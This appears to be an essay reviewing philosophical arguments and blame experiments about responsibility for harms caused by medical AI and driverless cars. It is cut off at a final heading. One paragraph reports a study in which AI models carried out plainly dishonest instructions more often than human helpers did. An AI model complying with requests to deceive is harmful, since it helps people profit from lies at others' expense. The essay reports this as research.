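In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If the harm can fairly be traced to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, nobody is a fitting target of blame, the demand to blame someone is mistaken, and there is still no gap.

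Tigard also points out that people often assign responsibility in complicated situations. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, give his example of pet owners, who answer for damage their animals cause even when they had no direct control and could not have foreseen it. The example works well for compensation but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. If a well-trained dog on a lead suddenly bites a child, the owner should apologise and pay the medical bills, but few people would think her a bad owner. Tigard's reply to the woman with the missed tumour is that her anger has no proper target. That may be true, but she could reasonably answer that the lack of a proper target is her complaint.

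Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may exist but asks when they occur. They cannot occur when someone was careless or malicious. An engineer who releases a self-driving car without trying to reduce its risks is to blame if it injures bystanders, however unpredictable the car is. Anyone who believes in gaps must therefore describe a case where everyone took due care and the machine's autonomy is still the reason nobody deserves blame.

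The mammogram case can meet this challenge if the tumour was so obvious that any competent radiologist would have seen it. A radiologist who missed it would have been careless, but software can miss it even when everyone has taken due care. If the tumour was faint, a careful radiologist might have missed it too, and nobody would have deserved blame even without the software. Responsibility gaps are therefore most likely when a machine that is good on average makes a mistake that no competent person would make.

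Königs also claims that these gaps do little harm. If they arise only when everyone took due care, developers can still be blamed for carelessness, so they still have an incentive to be careful, despite the common fear that they will grow careless if nobody can blame them. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even if they don't deserve blame for it.

This reply holds only if people can tell whether the developer took due care. A patient cannot see the developer's test results, and there may be no agreement yet on how much testing is enough for new kinds of software. A careless company could present its failure as an unforeseeable error, and only someone with access to its records could show otherwise. Developers therefore keep their incentive to be careful only if an outsider can inspect those records.

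Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can consistently accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it, because the word "gap" implies that something is missing. This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is. Königs could say that the loss is real but small compared with the lives a good machine might save. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to an older philosophical question about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks resentment is an essential part of treating people as responsible will take the patient's frustration more seriously than someone who mainly wants to prevent the next error.

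### Responsibility for directing the machine

Other philosophers look for responsibility among the people in charge of the system. Sven Nyholm compares these people to supervisors, who can be responsible for what others do under their direction without controlling every movement. Himmelreich makes a similar argument about officers who command autonomous weapons.

The comparison suits a robotaxi company, which decides where its cars drive, how fast they pass parked vans and when to update their software, and can take them all off the road at any time. If several cars have already misclassified pedestrians at dusk, managers who keep the fleet running after dark are responsible for the next injury, even though they did not steer the car. The company also benefits from every trip, unlike the injured pedestrian.

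But being in charge does not always make someone blameworthy. A head of radiology who trains and supervises a junior doctor well may have to explain the junior's mistake to the patient, but does not deserve blame for it. The junior can be blamed instead, but if software had made the mistake, nobody would be left to blame. The argument from direction is therefore a much better guide to who should answer for a harm than to who is at fault.

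Nyholm accepts that there is a responsibility gap in some cases. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) argues that medical software whose reasoning nobody can inspect does create such gaps, and that people should fill them voluntarily.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. Software that is more accurate than he is classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the software before and been wrong, so he drops his plan for a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the software, he would have trusted his own judgement.

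Suppose a doctor suspects cancer but defers to software that finds none, and the patient dies of it. Whether the doctor deserves blame depends on how often the software is wrong in such disagreements and how safe a biopsy is, not just on which of them is usually right. If the software is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, deferring is usually correct, but five patients have cancer that biopsies for all 100 would probably find. If a biopsy is fairly safe, deferring is a bad decision. If the software is right 9,999 times in 10,000, deferring is reasonable, and the death may be nobody's fault.

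For deaths of this second kind, Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to accept some responsibility, even though none is strictly to blame. They borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's term "forced supererogation" for situations where a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong for which nobody could blame them. For example, the hospital could apologise to the family and explain what happened, and the company could pay compensation and look for other patients with similar scans.

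Goetze argues that software developers are obliged to take responsibility in this way. They have a special connection to the harm, even if they don't deserve blame for it, because the system is a product of their decisions. Goetze finds a purely legal solution inadequate because a law that makes developers pay can seem arbitrary without a moral reason for choosing them.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could take responsibility simply by declaring that they do. Such a declaration could create a duty to explain, apologise or pay, much as a promise does, but it could not make someone deserve blame for what had already happened. The maker of the diabetic eye-screening system made a limited declaration of this kind by accepting liability for wrong results when the system is used properly.

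The proposals don't settle who must take responsibility or how much each person should accept. If taking responsibility is optional, a company can decline, as Doctronic at first did in its terms of service. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest dividing responsibility according to fault, the ability to prevent harm, and benefit from the activity. They also think a person can have part of a duty, like the monitoring team in the mammogram case, which had to report the problem but could not make the clinic act.

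Bleher and Braun warn that when responsibility could fall on many people, each may leave it to the others. They discuss a "digital tumour board", software that scores treatments for breast cancer patients by learning from doctors' past decisions. The developer, the hospital, the treating doctor and the head of department could all be held responsible for a bad recommendation. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap appears when nobody manages this uncertainty, so a hospital should decide who will be responsible before it starts using the software.

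### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping an autonomous system under "meaningful human control". Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter to its task. Under the tracing condition, its actions must trace back to someone who understands how it works and why its effects matter morally. Lang and colleagues explain that meeting both conditions helps prevent a responsibility gap.

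Suppose a doctor approves blood thinner renewals recommended by software, and one patient has recently developed a stomach ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous. The arrangement meets the tracking condition only if the ulcer would stop the renewal, either because the software checks for it or because the doctor sees it in the patient's record. If neither would detect the ulcer, the doctor's approval adds no safeguard against it. To meet the tracing condition, the doctor must know what the software checks, which problems it tends to miss, and that her approval releases the drug. A doctor whose name goes on renewals she never sees does not meet this condition, although a medical director who wrote the renewal rules might.

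The remote worker in the January school bus incident is a harder case. The boarding children were a decisive reason to wait, but the Waymo car failed the tracking condition because it stopped responding to that reason once it had the worker's wrong answer. Whether the worker meets the tracing condition depends on whether he or she could see the bus clearly and knew that a "No" would send the car past it. The people at Waymo who designed the exchange probably understood the system better than the worker did.

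Both examples show that adding a person does not guarantee control. A simple rule to wait for the stop arms, with no remote worker, would have met both conditions better, because the car's behaviour would trace back to the engineers who wrote the rule.

The conditions do not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. A robotaxi's passenger wants to arrive quickly, a pedestrian wants to cross safely, and the company wants to pay fewer remote workers. A car could respond perfectly to the company's reasons and still be dangerous. The conditions also do not prevent every responsibility gap, because well-understood screening software can respond to the right medical reasons and still miss an obvious tumour. They are more useful for judging an arrangement before anyone is hurt than for dividing the blame afterwards.

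### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger that is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. That person is usually the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system and no say in its design.

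Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will deserve blame, while Elish worries that people will blame somebody anyway. The two problems can occur together, because an angry public or a worried company has most reason to pick a scapegoat when nobody obviously deserves the blame. Custers and colleagues count this as a liability gap too, since the law may hold the wrong person liable merely because that person was closest.

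The Uber safety driver's case shows that an operator can be at fault when a machine fails. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to change the outcome, and whether somebody else put her in a job where failure was likely. She may deserve some blame even if her employer deserves more.

Having the final say isn't enough to make a person fully responsible. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who relies on software to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but cannot check the identification in the few seconds available. A doctor who sees only the software's summary of what a patient said is in much the same position. She can refuse to renew a prescription, but she can't notice a symptom the summary leaves out.

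The risk of scapegoating is also a reason to limit the proposal that people take responsibility without fault. A company can volunteer to pay for its software's errors with its own money, but if it asks its reviewing doctors to "take responsibility" for thousands of renewals, it shifts the burden to employees who may not feel free to refuse. Well-meaning hospitals could make this worse by responding to public demands for human oversight with a reviewer who cannot realistically catch mistakes.

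### Whether a machine can lift the burden

Even a person who does nothing wrong can carry a heavy moral burden. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that no bystander feels, and people would think less of him if he dismissed it easily. If a driverless lorry killed the child, there would be no driver to feel this regret.

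Danaher makes the broadest case for using machines to relieve people of such burdens. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and some wrong remains whatever one decides. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may make a defensible choice in saving the younger, but has still let the other die. Following Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict between desires, in which someone who chooses one holiday over another may go on wanting the one he gave up. Conflicts between beliefs are different, since someone who learns that he married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday.

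Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Another is that the duty with the better consequences overrides the other. Danaher replies that values such as freedom and health can't be measured on a common scale, and that each person is irreplaceable, so saving one cannot make up for losing another. But his case doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the burden on conscientious people is real if they are unsure and feel guilty whatever they choose.

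Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can pretend that it was not tragic, which is comforting but dishonest. They can make the choice and accept responsibility, which develops moral character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can hand it to someone else, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field. Usually, another person then suffers instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it avoids this harm.

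This relief is possible only if people accept the responsibility gap. If a hospital let software decide which patient got the last ventilator and then blamed a doctor for the result, the doctor would be no better off. Danaher therefore thinks some of these gaps are welcome. He limits the claim to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

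Most diagnostic decisions fall outside this argument because they are questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and a radiologist who gets one wrong has made a factual mistake. The tragic choice is between missed illnesses and false alarms, and people still make it when they set the cut-off for a positive result. Similarly, a driverless car may spare its passenger a terrible split-second choice, but only because engineers made that choice beforehand.

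Part of the moral burden has moved to the designers. They probably feel it less than doctors do, because an engineer who sets a diagnostic cut-off never meets the patients it affects. This spares engineers some distress but may not be good for patients, since guilt is one of the things that make people careful. Supervisors may end up with a heavier burden than before, because if software clears the easy scans, radiologists spend the whole day on difficult ones.

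Danaher considers a related objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the result. If hospital managers would have been responsible for dividing the budget themselves, they are still responsible when they let software divide it. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is tragic, and that nobody should have been blamed for a truly tragic choice anyway. This answer works only if the managers picked good software for a hard choice, rather than using software to hide an easy but unpopular one. Danaher accepts that companies may try this, and wants them to show publicly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it.

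A further objection is that victims are owed an explanation. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted, and the same seems true of someone injured by a car or a missed diagnosis. Danaher thinks it may sometimes be better for a machine not to reveal how it weighed values in a tragic choice, since an explicit trade-off puts the burden back on the people who approved it. This is hard to accept from a patient's point of view, because a woman who did not get a ventilator loses the chance to challenge the decision if nobody can say how the hospital's software made it.

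Separating blame from explanation makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, from an accountability gap, where nobody explains the harm, and a compensation gap, where nobody pays for it. His argument gives a good reason to tolerate a culpability gap after a tragic choice, but much less reason to tolerate an accountability gap. He would compensate victims through social insurance, which pays them without deciding who was at fault. A hospital could do the same and still require someone to tell each patient why it used the software and what priorities it had set.

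### A duty to delegate

If a machine makes fewer harmful mistakes than people do, it may be wrong not to use it. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars would kill 60. If the city keeps human drivers because it wants somebody to blame, it accepts 40 more deaths a year. Königs makes a similar point about weapons in his reply to Sparrow, who thinks it is disrespectful to kill people without anyone being responsible. Königs answers that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that this might even require autonomous weapons.

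The argument for a duty to use safer machines is strong, but it supports only the safest available arrangement. Suppose software misses 8 cancers in 100, a radiologist misses 12, and the two together miss 5. The duty is then to use both together, unless there are too few radiologists to read every scan. The machine must also be safer where people will use it. If a driverless car is safer on dry, wide streets, that does not create a duty to use it in snow.

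One reply is based on consent. Competent patients may refuse a treatment that would help them, so a screening programme could have a duty to offer the better software but no right to impose it. This reply is weaker for driving, because people who insist on driving themselves also endanger everyone they pass, while a patient who insists on a human radiologist mostly takes the extra risk herself. A driver's preference can't outweigh other people's safety if the difference in risk is large. But pedestrians never agreed to driverless cars either, so the decision belongs to elected officials and not to the company alone.

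Delegation also raises a problem of fairness, because a machine that makes fewer errors overall can make more for some people. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, 200 of them from a minority poorly represented in the software's training data. Radiologists miss 15% of cancers in both groups, or 150 in all. The software misses 60 among the other 800 women and 50 among the 200, or 110 in all. Using it would mean 40 fewer missed cancers overall, but the minority's miss rate would rise from 15% to 25%. A screening programme could use the software only for the majority's scans, which would reduce the total to 90 and leave nobody worse off, but the minority would still have good reason to ask when they would get software that worked for them.

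Driving risks are harder to separate in this way. If driverless cars cut deaths from 100 to 60 by protecting their passengers but killed ten more pedestrians than human drivers do, the city could not send the pedestrians to a different street, but it could make the cars drive more slowly. People who say that safer machines create a duty to delegate should accept the longer trips too, because the same concern for lives supports slower driving.

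The last reply is that nobody should hand a dangerous decision to a machine if no one can answer for the result. Sparrow treats this as an absolute condition in war, but it would be too strict in medicine. If autonomous reading saved ten lives a year, a hospital could hardly justify letting those ten patients die because it could not have fully explained a missed tumour in someone else.

Hospitals and companies seldom face such a stark choice, though. A hospital can explain why it adopted the software, how many tumours it expected the software to miss and who decided that this was acceptable. The developer can keep records, let outsiders inspect them and check whether other patients were affected. These steps take some money and staff time, but they rarely require giving up the safer machine. A company that refuses to take these steps can't excuse itself by pointing to the lives its product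 saves, because it could save those lives and still give the explanations.

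## Experiments on whom people blame

Because there are so few court rulings, researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases, called vignettes. Each participant reads one randomly chosen version of a story, and the versions differ in a single detail. Large groups formed this way will be similar on average in age, politics and sympathy for doctors, so a clear difference in blame probably comes from that detail.

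### Radiologists who overrule correct software

In a study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, participants read about a radiologist sued by a patient or the patient's family for missing an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 adults and a cancer for another 682. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who said no, and so sided with the patient.

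| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version. Participants were more likely to fault the radiologist when the software had found it than when the software had missed it too, by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. When the software had also missed it, participants were not clearly less likely to fault the radiologist than when there was no software. But only about 130 people read each version, so the study could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction in blame.

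Some penalty for overruling a correct warning is fair, because a radiologist who received the warning had information that a colleague without the software lacked. Its size should depend on how often the warnings are right, and most participants had no information about that. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". When participants learned that half of the alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the bleed case and by much less in the cancer case.

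The 1% figure also helped radiologists, perhaps because a bleed seems hard to see if such reliable software missed it. But software could have both of the error rates in the experiment and still miss half of all bleeds. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, and the software finds 100 of them and raises 100 false alarms. Half of its alarms are false, but only about 1% of its all-clears are wrong (100 of 9,800), because few patients have a bleed. Jurors who hear only the 1% figure could badly overestimate how good the software is, so they should also hear what share of bleeds it finds.

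A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects blame. As Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other they read it both before and after. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

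The second figure is close to the 56% who faulted a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice seems to remove most of the extra blame. This is a little surprising because the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, or they may have valued that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed both details together. The answer matters to hospitals because a second reading takes time, while noting a first impression before opening the AI's result might take very little.

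### Doctors who follow or reject treatment advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. The 1,356 American adults in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

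| Dose the doctor gave | Software recommended this dose | Software recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the software's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the unusual dose on the software's advice therefore received a higher rating than one who gave the standard dose against it, contrary to what the scholars had feared.

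Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The four versions came out in the same order, but the measured effect was much weaker, with the advantage of following the software shrinking to 0.42 points and that of standard care to 0.29. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently, so the drop may not reflect a shift in public opinion.

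Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and do not use lay juries in malpractice cases. The doctors were more lenient than the American public. They rated following the software at about 6 for either dose. Their lowest rating, 5.31, went to a doctor who chose the unusual dose against the software's advice. Medical experts may therefore be no more inclined than jurors to punish a doctor for following AI.

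Every story ended in harm, however, so a doctor who rejected the advice seemed to have rejected good advice, while a doctor who accepted it had followed bad advice. As in the radiology experiments, participants may mainly have been judging doctors for overruling software that turned out to be right. Real malpractice cases have the same bias. Nobody sues when a doctor ignores bad advice and the patient recovers, so jurors rarely hear about cases in which the doctor was right to overrule the software.

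### The incentive for defensive medicine

Baird argues in Penn State's article that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because a patient's lawyer can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. This leads to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Patients then face extra tests and worry, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

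Suppose software flags 60 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and she is right about 59 of them. If she trusts her own judgement, she misses one patient's cancer. That patient may sue, and the experiment suggests that about 79% of jurors would fault her, compared with 65% if she had worked without AI. If she calls all 60 patients back, she finds the cancer but gives 59 healthy people a test they did not need. She pays nothing for those tests, and hardly any of the 59 will sue. The decision should depend on what is best for the patients, and finding one more cancer might justify 59 extra tests, but her fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards the tests whether or not it does.

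*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. It adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, which would make it easy to prove years later that a radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

But the experiments measured how the public judges radiologists, not how radiologists behave. AI may also reduce a radiologist's legal risk by preventing mistakes. Suppose a radiologist would miss ten cancers a year without AI and six with it, and the AI had flagged all six. If every patient sued and her chance of losing matched the shares in the experiment, she would be more likely to lose each case with AI, but she would face fewer cases and lose about 4.7 of them instead of 6.5.

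Tobia and colleagues argue that a doctor who is confident that the software's advice would harm a patient should reject it, even if jurors tend to favour doctors who comply, because preventing the harm also prevents the lawsuit. Doctors are more tempted to practise defensive medicine when they are unsure and an extra test is cheap for the hospital.

### Drivers who share control with a car

The best-known driving experiments concern crashes in which a person and a car share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who should step in if the first makes a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian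 and the second failed to step in.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, in which 786 Americans took part. The ratings combine blame and causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives safely, car wrongly swerves | 19 | 84 |
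| Car drives safely, person wrongly swerves | 87 | 16 |
| Person drives at pedestrian, car fails to step in | 78 | 53 |
| Car drives at pedestrian, person fails to step in | 73 | 57 |

When only the person or only the car made a mistake, participants blamed whichever had made it, and blamed people and cars about equally. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more, whether that person was driving or supervising. They also blamed the car less for the same failure when a person had failed too than when a second machine had. In the version with two machine drivers, each received a blame score of about 68.

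Awad and Levine conclude that juries may put too little pressure on car makers to improve their designs, and that federal safety rules may have to do so instead. The size of the effect only modestly supports this. Participants blamed the person about 17 points more than the car in the first study, and 11 points more in a later one that presented the crash as a newspaper article. When the researchers repeated the newspaper version with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would be a weak basis for predicting a verdict. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault but still ordered the company to pay heavy damages.

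Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people excuse drivers who could hardly have prevented a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, they told 250 people about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast or reading the news, or daydreaming.

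Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver any less. They held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to look for a podcast. A driver who chooses a distraction is partly to blame for being unable to react, but this is harder to say of someone whose attention drifts after a long, uneventful drive, as most people's would. Blaming both about equally is how a driver can end up in a moral crumple zone.

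Praise may follow a different pattern from blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a driver and an active AI assistant about equally responsible when no crash occurred, but held the assistant much less responsible than the driver when there was a crash.

### Studies that blame the car more

By contrast, the Society for Risk Analysis's *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes a study of partly automated cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared automated cars with human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. Participants took this into account, but they blamed the automated cars more at every level of difficulty.

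The second finding is compatible with the first experiments on shared control because Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving a different car, while Awad and Levine compared a person and a machine in the same car. People may expect more of a driverless car than of a human driver, yet excuse an automated car if somebody inside it should have been watching. But Awad and Levine's second study found almost identical blame, about 76 points, for a fully automated car and for the driver of an ordinary one. The Society for Risk Analysis study conflicts with their results more directly, because it also concerned cars that people supervise. Nobody can yet say with confidence whom the public will blame more for a crash in a partly automated car.

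Blame also depends on whether the manoeuvre is legal. In Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, British participants read about vehicles that crossed the centre line of the road, for example to avoid a pedestrian or pass a cyclist. When crossing was illegal, they blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same manoeuvre. When it was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. People may accept that a human driver sometimes has to break a rule, but expect a machine to follow it.

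The findings are clearer for passengers in fully driverless cars. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the passenger and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. In Awad and Levine's second study, a car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received about 76 points when it drove alone, 60 when a person was supervising it and 49 when it was supervising a person. A company may therefore receive less blame for the same software failure if it keeps a person on duty, even one with little chance of catching the mistake.

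### Where the machine's share of blame goes

Experiments often let participants blame the machine itself, but a court cannot order software to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, the company that provided an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The stories concerned harms such as lost business data and a bad weight-loss plan. Participants then learned that the system could not legally be at fault and divided the blame again among the other three.

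In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Three people who read about a leaked manuscript each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, one gave the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell although its conduct had not changed.

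Of the 97 answers that had put some fault on the AI, 71 moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. This overstates the problem because it includes people who raised everyone else's share in proportion. The victim or user received more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new, so some of these increases may reflect second thoughts.

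A small shift in blame can still cost a victim compensation. In some American states, a victim who is even 1% at fault may recover nothing, and in others the cutoff is about 50%. None of the stories involved a car crash or a missed diagnosis, but the same shift could happen in those cases. Jurors who want to blame the software might assign part of its share to a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place or a patient who missed a follow-up appointment, instead of to the company that made it.

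### People who hand over the decision

Delegating may also change how people behave beforehand. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues ran experiments in which participants could earn more by misreporting a die roll, and some let a machine do the reporting. Participants cheated more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, than when they had to tell it exactly what to report for each roll. A general goal let them profit from a lie without spelling it out. AI models were also much more likely than human helpers to carry out completely dishonest instructions that participants wrote in ordinary language.

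This result does not apply well to a radiologist who relies on software to read a scan, because she gains nothing from a wrong answer. It may apply better to the managers who set the software's goals. A hospital manager who would never tell a doctor to ignore faint tumours might ask a developer to reduce follow-up tests. A robotaxi manager might ask for shorter journeys without mentioning the pedestrians whom faster cars would endanger. But the experiment cannot show how often managers would abuse such goals, because reducing tests or journey times can be sensible, whereas lying about a die roll is plainly wrong.

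An older experiment shows that delegating can reduce punishment when the delegate is a person. In Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), a participant could divide money unfairly or leave the decision to somebody else. If the other person made the unfair choice, those who lost out mainly punished that person and largely spared the delegator. Victims cannot punish a machine like this, so they may direct their anger at whoever used it. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* on property that can act by itself, participants never blamed the property more than its owner, but they judged both together, which may have encouraged them to compare the two.

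Professionals may also expect to carry the responsibility themselves. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about ambulances that drive without the crew touching the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers hardly changed for emergency journeys. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that some crews would feel responsible for a vehicle they were not driving.

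These studies provide little direct evidence about guilt. Participants who cheat more through a machine may feel less guilty, or they may find it easier to cheat. Even a clear result from a game played for small sums would be weak evidence about a doctor whose patient has died. Researchers would learn more by interviewing doctors and safety drivers after real errors made with and without automation, although they could not assign those errors at random.

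### What a short story leaves out

Participants in the medical experiments read a short text and judged alone. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants in the *Nature Health* experiment first learned that radiologists must show the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. Real jurors would also hear experts argue about what radiologists ordinarily do and lawyers question how reliable the software was. These arguments could weaken the effect of a correct warning, much as the error rates did.

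Jurors also discuss the case with one another, which could make an effect larger or smaller. In the brain-bleed experiment, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from each group, the chance that most of them would initially side with the patient would rise from about 56% to 92%. If juries usually follow their first majority, a 17-point difference in individual opinions could become a 36-point difference in verdicts. If discussion instead leads jurors to ask how often the AI raises false alarms, the difference could shrink.

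Jurors in a real trial may also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that an abnormality can look obvious to jurors once somebody has pointed it out, and they then find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. This hindsight bias would also count against a radiologist who had no AI. If most jurors already fault the radiologist after seeing the scan, fewer are left for a correct AI warning to sway, so the experiments may overstate how much difference the AI would make in court.

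## Experiments on whether human supervisors catch machine errors

Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But blaming supervisors for a machine's mistake is fair only if they could have prevented the harm. Several experiments have tested how often supervisors catch such mistakes.

### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the share of cases that end in error is

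e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The term e(1 − c) represents machine errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)w represents new errors that the reviewer adds. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, which means ec must be greater than (1 − e)w.

Suppose software misreads 3% of 10,000 scans, and a radiologist who reviews them overrules 1% of its correct readings. Without review there are 300 errors. If she catches 45% of them, she corrects 135 but adds 97 by overruling correct readings, which leaves 262. If she catches only 20%, she corrects 60 and the total rises to 337. Her review reduces the total only if she catches more than about 32% of the software's errors.

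The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. If the software misreads 1% of 10,000 scans and the reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of its correct readings, she spoils 99 correct readings and has to catch 99 of the 100 errors just to break even. A reviewer who improves the results of mediocre software could therefore worsen those of good software, unless she overrules it less often.

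The formula counts all errors equally. If the 60 errors she catches are missed cancers and the 97 she adds are unnecessary second tests, a hospital could reasonably want the review even though the total number of errors rises.

### Readers given wrong advice

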